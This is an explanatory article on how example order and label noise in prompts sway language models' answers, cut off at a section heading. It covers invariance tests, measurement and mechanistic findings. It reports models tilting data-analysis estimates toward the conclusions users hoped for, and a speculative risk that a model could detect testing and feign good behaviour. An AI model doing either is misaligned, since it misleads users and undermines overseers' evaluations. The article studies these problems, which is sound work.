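# Example order and label noise as tests of consistent behaviour in AI assistants

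## How a model learns a task from examples in its prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to learn a task from its prompt alone. The prompt is the text the model receives before it answers, and it can include a few worked examples along with the question. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that govern its output, do not change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the first full account of this ability and introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights.

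Users give an assistant worked examples to show it what they want. The examples also have features the user didn't intend, such as their order or a mistake in one of them. A well-behaved assistant should follow the user's intent and ignore these features. Researchers can test for this by reordering the examples or adding a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes.

### A prompt of four restaurant reviews

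The prompt below sets up a small task, sorting restaurant reviews by sentiment.

```
Review: The soup was cold and nobody came to take it back.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Best dumplings I have eaten in years.
Sentiment: positive

Review: We waited an hour for a burnt pizza.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Friendly staff and a lovely terrace.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Small portions, but I would go back tomorrow.
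Sentiment:
```

Each of the first four pairs is a demonstration, a worked example made of an input (the review) and its label. The words "positive" and "negative" are the label words for the two classes. The fifth review, whose label is missing, is the query. This is one of 24 possible orders for the four demonstrations. The prompt contains no instruction, so a reader has to infer from the pattern that the missing word should indicate whether the customer was pleased.

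A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any text it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. To use the model as a classifier, a researcher looks only at the probabilities of the two label words. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.60 and "negative" 0.20, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over all other tokens. Dividing both figures by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.75 for "positive" and 0.25 for "negative". The model's answer is the label y with the highest value of

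P(y | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃, y₃, x₄, y₄, x)

where x₁ to x₄ are the four reviews, y₁ to y₄ their labels, and x the query. Everything to the right of the bar is the prompt, so a change to any demonstration can move the probabilities even though the query stays the same. A fall from 0.75 to 0.55 leaves the answer at "positive", while a fall to 0.45 flips it. A researcher who records the probabilities can therefore notice an effect that the answers alone would hide.

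Learning from examples in a prompt does not change the model's weights. Fine-tuning, the older way to teach a model a task, continues its training and produces a model with new weights. Brown and colleagues put the number of examples needed for fine-tuning at thousands to hundreds of thousands. They gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 demonstrations, about as many as fitted into its prompt. The model retains nothing from the prompt once it is gone, and the same model can sort restaurant reviews for one customer while it drafts letters for another.

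"Learning" may be too strong a word for what a model does with the restaurant prompt. Developers train language models on text that includes many reviews, and a current model could classify the fifth review from a plain instruction, without any demonstrations. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one from its training. Which it does depends partly on its prior, which is the answer it would give, or the probability it would assign to each possible rule, before seeing the demonstrations. In the restaurant prompt, the prior already favours the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative", so the demonstrations do little more than show the format of the answer.

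Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, call this use of demonstrations capability elicitation, because the prompt draws out something the model can already do. They contrast it with in-context steerability, the ability to override a prior using information in the prompt. Their example of steerability is writing an email in the user's own style. A model can't work out from general knowledge how a particular person writes, so it has to learn that from samples or a description.

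A test can also stop the model from relying on prior knowledge. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) used ICLEval, a benchmark that replaces facts with hash strings, which are meaningless runs of characters, so that a correct answer can come only from the demonstrations. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, got 87% of the items right when it had to look up an entry in a dictionary, but 7% when it had to check whether a string followed a format. Evidently, a model can be good at finding something in the prompt and still be poor at inferring a rule from it.

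### Four changes to the same prompt

The table shows the restaurant prompt after each kind of change, with a word or two in place of each review. The query is the same in every row. Label changes have two rows, one for renaming and one for reversal.

| Version | Demonstrations, in the order shown to the model |
|---|---|
| Original | soup: negative; dumplings: positive; pizza: negative; terrace: positive |
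| Reordered | dumplings: positive; terrace: positive; soup: negative; pizza: negative |
| Labels renamed | soup: foo; dumplings: bar; pizza: foo; terrace: bar |
| Labels reversed | soup: positive; dumplings: negative; pizza: positive; terrace: negative |
| Some labels wrong | soup: positive; dumplings: positive; pizza: negative; terrace: positive |
| Unrelated examples added | soup: negative; dumplings: positive; 17 + 5: 22; pizza: negative; terrace: positive |

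Reordering keeps every review with its label, so the prompt contains the same evidence. Renaming replaces the familiar labels with arbitrary words, and a model that follows the new labels will answer the query with "bar". Reversal is harder for the model because the examples consistently contradict the ordinary meanings of the labels. A single wrong label, such as "positive" for the cold soup, fits no consistent rule and looks like a mistake. The sum in the last row is unrelated to the restaurant reviews.

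An assistant should treat reversed labels differently from reordered examples, because a user who reverses every label may well be giving an instruction, while hardly anyone means something by the order of their examples.

Three papers made such edits a subject of research. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that prompts biased GPT-3 towards labels that appeared often or late among the examples, and towards words common in its training text. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) showed that changing only the order of the examples could move accuracy from near the best known to the level of chance. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels with random ones and found that performance fell by five percentage points or less in nearly all the models tested.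 These models are long out of date, but the experiments are easy to repeat on new ones.

### Where demonstrations occur now

For a task as simple as sorting reviews, an instruction can now usually replace the demonstrations used with GPT-3. Demonstrations are still common, though, and some were never intended as demonstrations.

Developers write many of these prompts. A company that builds a product on a language model usually places a fixed block of text before whatever its users type. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, includes a block very similar to the restaurant prompt, with three product reviews labelled Positive, Neutral and Negative. The block belongs in what OpenAI calls a developer message, which its models prioritise over messages from users. The three reviews had to come in some order, and the developer presumably meant nothing by it.

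Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2, describes examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer the format, tone and structure of an answer. It also tells developers to vary their examples enough that Claude "doesn't pick up unintended patterns", which suggests that current models sometimes do.

Users also supply demonstrations, often as samples of their own writing. Anthropic lets people upload documents to its Claude assistant, which then generates a matching style. Unlike most demonstrations, a writing sample shows an output without the request that led to it, and the model has to infer what the samples have in common. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested whether models could imitate everyday authors from a few samples and found clear limits.

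*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) measured how far a model falls short of matching a writer's style from examples. Sawant gave Qwen 3 32B, a mid-sized open model, five posts by each of 50 bloggers and asked for new posts in the same style. A separate program trained to recognise authorship then scored how similar two sets of texts were. Real posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 on average, and real posts by different bloggers scored 0.626. The model's imitations scored 0.508 against the blogger they were meant to match, and 0.484 when the model had seen no samples, a negligible difference. The samples did have some effect, since the program could usually identify which imitations had the same target, but every imitation still read more like the model than like any of the bloggers.

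Past turns of a conversation are a third source of examples. A model receives the earlier exchanges along with each new message, and its own replies in them look just like worked examples. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that models treat them as examples. As a model writes a new reply, its attention (the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens) falls heavily on the matching positions in its previous replies, a pattern that fits copying. The paper also tested agents, models that act in an environment step by step, on eight games and simulated tasks. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points when it could see its whole history and 64.9 when it could see only the last six rounds. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 64.6 with its whole history and 66.0 with the last six rounds.

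*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports similar results for ordinary conversations. Models often answered about as well with a shortened history as with the full one. In mathematics problems spread over several turns, removing the model's own earlier replies recovered some of the accuracy the model had lost.

Many agents also retrieve their own demonstrations by storing a record of each finished task and adding the records most similar to a new task to the prompt. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. One of them answers clinicians' questions about health records by writing code, and it consults four past cases each time. With a fixed memory of 100 correct cases, it answered 16.9% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 13.0% when it stored every run, including its mistakes, and rose to 38.9% when it stored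 only the runs that had produced the right answer, although this memory was less than half the size of the one that kept everything. A driving agent showed the same pattern, and an agent that detects network attacks showed it only faintly. Xiong and colleagues attribute the harm from stored mistakes to what they call experience following: the more closely a retrieved case resembles the new task, the more closely the agent's output resembles the output in that case, including any errors.

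Retrieved records are still useful. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared a plain agent with one that retrieves raw records of its past runs. The records raised the success rate for all three models tested on all three benchmarks. With Gemma-4-31B on simulated household chores, the rate rose from 72.7% to 96.0%. They describe a problem that arises when an agent also derives general rules from its records. A faulty rule shapes the next run, the record of that run enters the memory, and the agent can derive the same rule again even after someone has deleted the first copy. Their evidence is an association between earlier and later rules, which is consistent with this loop but does not prove it. Some developers now train agents to use retrieved records. The model in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) learns during training to use complete past runs that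 a search places in its prompt, and its weights then stay fixed while it works.

### Why small tasks can bear on a model's character

A model's character here means the set of dispositions it shows across many tasks: whether it does what the user means, whether incidental details of presentation can sway it, and whether it drops a habit when the user shows it something different. A prompt containing five restaurant reviews is useful for studying these dispositions because it is easy to control. A researcher can change one feature of the prompt, keep the query fixed, and count how many answers change over thousands of queries, for very little money and without anyone having to judge the output.

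Researchers lose that control with richer tasks, such as imitating an author's style. In Sawant's study, an AI judge checked each generated post for five traits of the target author's style, and its scores were almost unrelated to the authorship program's. The judge even found more of a blogger's traits in some of the imitations than in the blogger's own posts. If a researcher reorders the writing samples and a score like this moves, it is hard to tell what has changed, whereas a one-word label is either the same as before or different.

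Small tasks have also revealed a tendency that standard tests miss. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Many of their tasks are tiny, such as predicting a person's next survey answer from earlier ones. Instruction tuning lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On standard tests of knowledge and skill, also with examples in the prompt, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. The assistants had kept their abilities, but they were now generally less influenced by a user's examples that departed from their own expectations. The models were small, with 8 to 14 billion weights, and the largest current assistants may differ.

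A flipped label on a single query reveals nothing about a model's character, since the two probabilities may have been almost equal and any nudge would have tipped them. Flips that run in one direction over many queries, for instance towards whichever label came last, are better evidence, because near-ties alone would not produce such a bias. There is some reason to think that a bias in a toy task predicts something about an assistant at work, since the agents that Xiong and colleagues studied copied wrong answers from their own records in tasks very different from sorting reviews. But a record of a past task is much longer than a one-word label and gives a model more information to use, so the size of an effect in the restaurant prompt does not indicate its size in an agent.

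## What a consistency requirement demands

Reordering the four restaurant reviews should not change the model's answer, but renaming their labels should. Each requirement applies to a pair of prompts, so no single answer can satisfy or violate it. Both requirements have a standard mathematical form.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let x be the original prompt, f(x) the model's answer to it, and g an edit, so that g(x) is the edited prompt. A model is invariant under the edit if

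f(g(x)) = f(x)

for every prompt x that the requirement covers. Suppose g moves the dumplings and terrace reviews to the top. The query, "Small portions, but I would go back tomorrow", should then get the same label as before, and likewise for all 24 possible orders. Adding the unrelated sum, 17 + 5: 22, also calls for invariance.

Equivariance lets the answer change, but only in step with the edit:

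f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

Here g′ is the edit to the answer that corresponds to the edit to the prompt. If g replaces "negative" with "foo" and "positive" with "bar" in every demonstration, g′ makes the same replacement in the answer, so a model that answered "positive" should now answer "bar". If it still answers "positive", it is not using the user's new labels, and if it answers "foo", it has swapped them. The probability should also carry over, so if the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.75, it should now give "bar" 0.75. Invariance is the special case in which g′ leaves the answer unchanged.

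The same formula covers reversed labels, with g′ swapping the two words, if the user intends the reversal as a new code. The formula doesn't show whether the user intends this. A single wrong label changes the evidence slightly, which may or may not justify a different answer, and the formula doesn't show that either.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a more general form that covers both requirements: if a relation R holds between two inputs, a relation S must hold between the outputs. For reordering, R is "the same demonstrations in a different order" and S is "the same label". They score each pair of prompts and answers with a function

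φ = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] − 1

where the bracket equals 1 if the implication holds and 0 if it fails. A consistent pair therefore scores 0 and a violation scores −1. Two unrelated prompts score 0 whatever the answers are, because the requirement doesn't apply to them.

The general form also covers cases where no formula could produce the second answer from the first. In one of their examples, developers train a model to accept a new statement about the Meiji emperor. The model should then reject any statement that contradicts the new one, so R and S are both "contradicts".

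Pres and colleagues want developers to adopt such requirements because most training and testing looks at one answer at a time. Their main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user believes. Each answer can look reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only when someone compares the answers given to users with different beliefs. Similarly, the restaurant query is mixed enough that a reader might accept either label, but a change in the order of the examples is not a good reason for a model to change its label.

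### Why the requirement concerns meanings

Assistants usually produce text by picking each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can yield different text on two runs. An assistant could therefore fail a test that required identical text from two versions of a prompt, even if the versions were the same.

The requirement has to apply to the probabilities instead, and for free text it has to apply to the probabilities of meanings. Suppose a model answers the original prompt with "positive" half of the time and "The customer was pleased" a quarter of the time, and a reordering swaps these two figures. The probability of every string has changed a good deal. The probability that the answer means "pleased" is still 0.75, and the user has lost nothing. Written out, the requirement is

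P(m | g(x)) = P(m | x)

for every meaning m, where P(m | x) is the total probability of all the strings that express m.

This requirement differs from the general objective of Pres and colleagues, which scores pairs of sampled answers. A model that gives "positive" a probability of 0.75 in both versions meets the requirement, yet two independent samples agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If S requires the same label, the average score is −0.375, and the model can reach 0 only by always giving the same label. That may suit a classifier, but it would be a poor standard for someone who asks for story ideas and wants a different one each time. However, Pres and colleagues state the goal as nearly equal distributions for one of their cases, the influence of a user's background.

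### The argument for consistency

The case for requiring consistency is short:

- The two prompts carry the same request and the same evidence.
- A response should depend only on the request and the evidence.
- So the two responses should agree.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

Two prompts may never make quite the same request, because no wording is neutral. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They tested the same pairs with four instructions, which stressed support, contradiction, missing information or nothing in particular. Across the four instructions, the label changed at least once for 57% of the pairs with SmolLM2-1.7B, 35% with Mistral-7B and 24% with Qwen3-4B.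 The supposedly neutral instruction was also an unreliable baseline. Mistral recognised 19% of the contradictions and labelled 62% of all pairs correctly with that instruction, compared with 45% and 71% when the instruction stressed contradiction.

Some of those changes may be legitimate, since an instruction to look for contradictions is a slightly different request. Reordering demonstrations is a much cleaner edit because it doesn't change the wording of any example. No order is neutral, because some review has to come last, but invariance only requires the versions to agree with each other, so none of them has to be the standard.

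Someone still has to judge that two prompts are equivalent. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may seem only to replace the problem of specifying good answers with that of specifying which answers should match. They reply that checking whether two responses agree is much easier than writing a consistent response, and that language models can do the checking. They also warn that a judge trained on human feedback inherits the known faults of that feedback, including a bias toward plausible explanations. With demonstrations, a short program can confirm that two prompts contain the same examples, which removes most of this problem. But the program can't show whether the order mattered to the user, who might have added the last example to correct an earlier one.

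Another objection to the premise that a response should depend only on the request and the evidence is that a reader with limited attention cannot treat all positions alike. This is true of today's language models. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) explains that the representation a model builds at each position draws only on the text to its left. A model processes the soup review with nothing before it and the terrace review with three examples before it. If the two reviews swap places, the model builds a different representation of each, even though the wording of each review is unchanged.

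Liu and Chu tracked what happens inside small models when two prompts have the same meaning but different wording. An image classifier tends to pull pictures of the same class together as it processes them. The language models did the opposite. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between the internal states of the two prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. They relate this distance to the output through an approximate bound:

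|Δ log P| ≤ ‖∇ log P‖ · ‖Δh‖

Here Δ log P is the change in the log probability of the next token, ∇ log P measures how sensitive that log probability is to the internal state, and Δh is the difference between the two states. The inequality alone explains little, because the output may change only slightly even when the bound is large, and the approximation holds best when the states are close. Liu and Chu obtained more direct evidence by forcing the two states to coincide at a chosen layer, which made the model less sensitive to the wording.

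These findings explain why models are inconsistent, but they don't excuse it. There may also be an explanation for why an examiner marks essays more harshly at the end of the day, but the late essays still deserve the marks they would have got in the morning. Limited attention would be a better defence if the prompt were too long for the model to use all of it, but four short reviews are nowhere near that limit. The objection does show that nobody should expect exact invariance from a model by default, so a realistic requirement has to specify how much variation is tolerable.

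### Cues about what the user hopes to hear

Users often reveal which answer they would like. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether such cues change what models find in data. They invented price records for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had been part of a merger. They designed the records so that the merger eventually raised prices by about 10% in maternity, 8% in cardiology and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in three other departments.

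Fourteen models analysed these records by writing and running code. A neutral prompt asked whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the other two prompts, the user wanted to show either that they do or that they do not. Most models analysed the data 30 times under each prompt. The models with the most accurate estimates under the neutral prompt often changed them the most when the user wanted to find no effect. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 cut their estimates sharply. The pattern held when Allen and Peterson relabelled the hospitals as shops.

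They use the term "selective invariance" for the property these models lack. A model with this property should respond to the data and the question, and ignore cues about the desired result. They compare a model without it to a calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 because the user has said the answer needs to be 5. They add that an assistant may still present a finding in a way that suits the user, as long as the finding itself stays the same.

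"I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices" can reasonably be read as a request for the best case on one side, such as a lawyer might make. If so, the prompts are different requests, and a lower estimate is a fault only if the model presents it as impartial. The evidence linking accuracy to instability is also limited to fourteen models from four companies, and all of those models now have stronger successors. Still, the models shifted their estimates on a plain question of fact, and a user who had phrased a hypothesis carelessly would have received a misleading answer.

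### Consistently wrong

A model that classifies every review as "negative" gives the same answer in all 24 orders of the examples, so it is perfectly invariant. If "foo" replaces "negative" and "bar" replaces "positive", it always answers "foo", so it is also perfectly equivariant. But on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, it is right half of the time, the same as random guessing.

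If a question has a single right answer and a model gives two different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement between the answers doesn't show that they are right. Pres and colleagues recognise that a model trained only for consistency could learn a useless habit, such as giving cautious replies that never contradict each other. They would combine consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers. They also leave open when a consistency requirement would make a model harmfully rigid.

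Determinism is another property that people can mistake for consistency. A developer can make a model deterministic by having it always choose the most probable token, so the same prompt always produces the same text. But the model can still answer "positive" every time with the examples in one order and "negative" every time with them in another. A model that samples its answers isn't deterministic, but it can give each answer the same probability in both orders.

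Confidence calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence should be correct. A model that assigned 0.5 to both labels for every review in the balanced test would be well calibrated and consistent but useless. A model can also be well calibrated within each of two example orders and still assign different probabilities to the same review. Pres and colleagues count calibration as a special type of consistency requirement, between a model's reports about itself and its performance. Unlike agreement between two orders, calibration has to be checked against correct answers from an outside source.

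Pres and colleagues also discuss a more speculative danger. If training requires a model to be consistent across very many contexts, and to describe its own behaviour accurately, the simplest solution may be for the model to form a stable representation of itself. That representation could help it recognise when people are testing it, and a model with bad aims could use that knowledge to look well behaved. They don't consider this a decisive objection, since a model that behaves consistently and describes itself faithfully should be easier to oversee. The worry applies far less to a requirement to ignore the order of four reviews than to the broad self-consistency they propose.

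### Measuring inconsistency

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of queries whose answer changes between two versions of a prompt. If a model labels the same 1,000 reviews twice, with the demonstrations in a different order each time, and 80 labels differ, the flip rate is 8%.

Many researchers instead report the spread in accuracy across versions, either as the gap between the best and the worst or as the standard deviation. This can hide a lot of inconsistency, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. If a reordering corrects 100 of the 1,000 labels and makes another 100 wrong, accuracy stays the same while the flip rate is 20%. But accuracy can't move by ten points unless at least 10% of the labels change.

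The result also depends on how many versions are tested. Kim and colleagues counted a pair of sentences as unstable if any two of their four instructions led to different labels. A fifth instruction could have raised the count but not lowered it. A figure based on all 24 orders of the restaurant reviews is therefore not comparable with one based on two orders.

Sampling adds a further complication, since some answers would have changed anyway. Let p be the probability of "positive" in the original order and q its probability after a reordering. Two runs of the original prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 37.5% when p is 0.75. One run of each version disagrees with probability

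p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

To isolate the effect of the edit, a researcher runs each version more than once and subtracts the average disagreement between runs of the same version from the disagreement between versions. In a task with two labels, the result is exactly (p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities that the assistant gives the first label under each version.

Suppose the reordering lowers the probability from 0.75 to 0.55. The two versions then disagree 47.5% of the time, while runs of the same version disagree 43.5% of the time on average, a difference of 4 percentage points. The 47.5% makes the effect of the reordering look too large because it includes random variation between runs, while the 4% makes a shift of 20 percentage points look trivial because it is the square of that shift. Comparing p and q directly avoids both problems, and if a developer doesn't disclose the probabilities,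 a researcher can estimate them from repeated runs. Allen and Peterson used repeated runs in a similar way. The estimates moved towards the result the user wanted, which random variation would not produce.

A researcher can also remove the randomness by taking the most probable label each time. The flip rate then exaggerates small shifts between nearly tied labels and misses any shift that doesn't change the label. Measuring how far each example's probabilities move avoids both problems.

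### Edits that must change the answer

If a test contains only edits that should change nothing, a model that labels every review a complaint would get a perfect score. Software testers have long used a broader approach. For many programs nobody knows the right output in advance, so testers check whether two outputs are related as they should be. For instance, they can check a sine routine by confirming that it gives the same result for x and π − x.

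In 2020 Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues applied this approach to language software in CheckList, a method for building tests from small edits. Its invariance tests use edits that should not change a prediction, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet to an airline. Its directional tests use edits with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to the tweet should not make a program rate its sentiment as more positive.

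The restaurant prompt allows the same pairing. For every reordering of the demonstrations, a researcher can also edit the query, for example by changing "but I would go back tomorrow" to "and I would never go back", which makes "negative" the right label. The model that detects only complaints passes the reordering test but fails this one, because it outputs "negative" both before and after the edit. A model that reacts to every edit fails in the opposite way, so a fair score has to count both stability and responsiveness.

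### What developers and the law require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, requires a model to obey instructions from users and developers, except in certain categories that call for a refusal or a deliberately limited answer. This requirement clearly covers a developer who writes "label each review as positive or negative", but it doesn't settle whether four examples with reversed labels count as an instruction.

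OpenAI has revised the document since the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026, and two of them are related to this subject. The October update lets models treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. This matters for agents that retrieve their own past cases and use them as examples. The August 2026 update clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and a wrong label in a demonstration is arguably similar to a false premise. None of the changes described in the notes deals directly with worked examples.

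OpenAI also tests whether its models follow the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that use single short conversations, each with its own scoring guide. Pres and colleagues criticise this practice. A model could pass every item and still answer differently after a reordering, because no item compares two answers.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the company's final authority on what it wants Claude to be, although Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. It contains one explicit invariance requirement, which is that Claude should behave the same whether or not anyone is testing or observing it. Under the document, Claude should also interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For demonstrations, this means Claude should avoid copying an obvious labelling mistake or "correcting"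 a reversal that the user intended, but the document gives no rule for distinguishing a mistake from an intended reversal.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. As adopted in 2024, it requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This requirement concerns the level of performance over time, so a system that is right 90% of the time every month could satisfy it while giving different answers to equivalent prompts. More relevant here, the article also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and to have protection against inputs designed to cause mistakes.

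Article 15 does not mention examples in a prompt. Suppose a recruiter shows a screening system four sample ratings, and the system would have rejected different applicants if the samples had come in another order. Nobody chose that order to cause a mistake, so a regulator who objected would have to argue that the result is the kind of inconsistency the article covers.

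## Renamed and reversed labels

When a user renames the labels in the restaurant prompt, equivariance requires the answer to be renamed in the same way. If c is the code that gives each label word its new word, the requirement is

P(c(y) | x₁, c(y₁), …, x₄, c(y₄), x) = P(y | x₁, y₁, …, x₄, y₄, x)

for every label y.

Each label needs its own new word. If "foo" replaced both "positive" and "negative", the examples would no longer separate praise from complaints. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested this case on four small models by giving all eight demonstrations the label "foo". The models answered "foo" with a probability above 92%, and nothing in the prompt supported any other answer.

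### Invented words and near-synonyms

"Foo" and "bar" have no meaning that could help or mislead a model, so it has to work out the classes from the examples. The formula is slightly too strict for this case, because the words "positive" and "negative" indicate that the task is about sentiment, and replacing them removes that evidence. If the user also replaces the heading "Sentiment" with an arrow, as researchers often do, "foo" could mark an unhappy customer or any review that mentions a fault. Both rules fit the four demonstrations, but they give different labels to "Small portions, but I would go back tomorrow". A model that was 75% confident of "positive" may reasonably be less confident of "bar". A fairer test is to swap "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which should swap their probabilities because neither word suggests either class.

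Models readily adopt invented labels. In a task whose real labels were "dog" and "cat", Liu labelled each demonstration with one of five words: "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" or "orb". The models put between 42% and 67% of their probability on these words and less than 0.2% on "dog", the correct answer by ordinary standards. Liu treats this as a failure because the invented labels followed no rule and so carried no information. But a user who labels every example with an invented word presumably wants an invented word back. Because no invented word was correct for any example, the test could not measure whether the models can pick the right label.

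Older models were sensitive even to near-synonyms, which should cause the least trouble because "good" and "bad" mean almost the same as "positive" and "negative". Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, cites work from 2021 in which replacing "positive" with "great" could shift accuracy by tens of percentage points. Some of that shift may be legitimate. For example, a customer who would go back despite complaining about small portions was pleased but didn't think the meal was great. A researcher should check that people would apply both words to the same reviews before counting a changed answer as an error.

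### When "positive" marks a complaint

If the two familiar words are swapped, a model that follows the code should label the fifth review "negative" because its author was pleased. Whether the user wants that answer depends on why the labels are reversed.

A user may give a label their own meaning for an ordinary reason. In medicine, a positive test detects the condition the doctor was checking for, which is often bad news. A restaurant that screens its reviews for complaints could likewise label each complaint "positive". A model that applied the usual meaning would then send the manager favourable reviews instead of complaints.

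A reversal can also be a puzzle, as in an arithmetic example from *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025). The prompt contained two worked sums, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, followed by 8 − 3. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all answered 11, treating the minus sign as a plus, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 5. This was a single question to models that are now old, but most people would probably also read the prompt as a puzzle and answer 11.

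The remaining possibility is that the labels were reversed by mistake. If each label independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, all four would be wrong about six times in a million, so the agreement between the examples makes careless labelling unlikely. It doesn't rule out a single slip that reverses every label at once, such as confusing the codes 0 and 1 when exporting a spreadsheet.

Even then, there is a case for following the examples. If the answers go into the same spreadsheet as the examples, "positive" will mean the same thing in every row, and the user can fix the whole column by swapping the two labels. If the model reverted to the ordinary meanings, the column would use "positive" in two different senses.

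The case against following the reversed labels is that people will see them without the examples. A colleague who sees "positive" beside a complaint will assume the word has its ordinary meaning. The prompt may also contain evidence for that meaning, such as the heading "Sentiment" in the restaurant prompt, and four short examples are weak evidence to the contrary.

An assistant that can write a full sentence can avoid most of this difficulty by following the examples and mentioning that they use "positive" for complaints. If it can give only one word, following the examples seems the better default when they all agree and nothing else in the prompt contradicts them. If a heading or an instruction contradicts them, either reading is defensible, but the assistant should at least stick to one. If it follows the reversed code for half of the reviews and the ordinary meanings for the other half,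 its labels are useless to the user whichever explanation is correct.

### How a model looks up a label

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three small models find the right label when the labels are invented words. The models were Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all without instruction tuning. Each prompt listed up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label, and ended with a new sentence and an arrow.

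Attention heads do much of the work. A language model has hundreds of these components, arranged in layers. A head compares what is relevant at the current position with a key stored at each earlier position, and it copies the value stored wherever the two match. A dictionary is organised in a similar way, with the headword as the key and the definition as the value. Applied to the foo/bar version of the restaurant prompt, the process has five steps:

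1. At each label, the model stores the label word as a value. About twenty heads in the middle layers add a key, which is the class of the sentence before it. The "foo" after the cold soup therefore gets the key "complaint" and the value "foo".
2. At the final arrow, the model works out the class of the new review, in this case praise.
3. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare this class with the stored keys and copy the labels whose keys match. Here they copy "bar" from the dumplings and the terrace.
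4. About two dozen "brake" heads push against whichever label appeared last. This happens to be "bar" as well, so they weaken the correct answer.
5. The last layers turn the result into probabilities for the next word.

Gao and Gao used the margin to measure each step. The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct label's probability to the other label's, measured in nats. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 have a ratio of 3, so the margin is about 1.1 nats. A margin of zero means the two labels are equally probable, and each additional nat multiplies the ratio by about 2.7.

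They then compared pairs of prompts that differed in only one respect, copying parts of the model's internal state from one prompt into the other. Swapping "foo" and "bar" everywhere also changed the correct answer. In Qwen3-4B, the values stored at the labels in nine of the upper layers accounted for 86% of the effect. When they instead replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class and kept its label, the margin fell by 2.87 nats, of which the keys in the same layers accounted for 2.35. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class made almost no difference. So the model stores the class and the label separately, as the five steps require.

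This separation explains why a model can be equivariant when the labels are invented words. Renaming the labels changes the values but not the keys, so the readers still find the same examples and copy the new words from them.

The brakes lower the margin, but on average they also cancel a recency bias that arises because the readers attend more to recent labels. Removing 24 brakes from Qwen3-4B raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but the model then favoured whichever label came last. The brakes don't cancel the bias on every prompt. Reordering the examples left the average margin unchanged but moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. A search for one responsible component can fail because the brakes act together. In Llama-3.2-3B, no single head in the upper layers changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, yet removing 24 brakes together raised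 it by 1.90.

The lookup also works poorly until a label has repeated. With one example per class, the model found the right label about 20% of the time, compared with 60–80% for two examples and 96% for six. When no label repeats, the readers direct most of their attention to the first position and copy nothing useful. This may be a sensible default, because most text contains no code to follow. When Gao and Gao trained tiny models from scratch, the same behaviour appeared only if the training penalised looking up labels that had not repeated.

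The lookup also needs a class that the model already represents. The models didn't learn to sort words by their third letter or by whether they had an odd or even number of letters, however many examples they were given. A user can give praise and complaints any labels, but can't use examples to teach these models labels for a distinction they don't already make.

### Why reversed labels end near a tie

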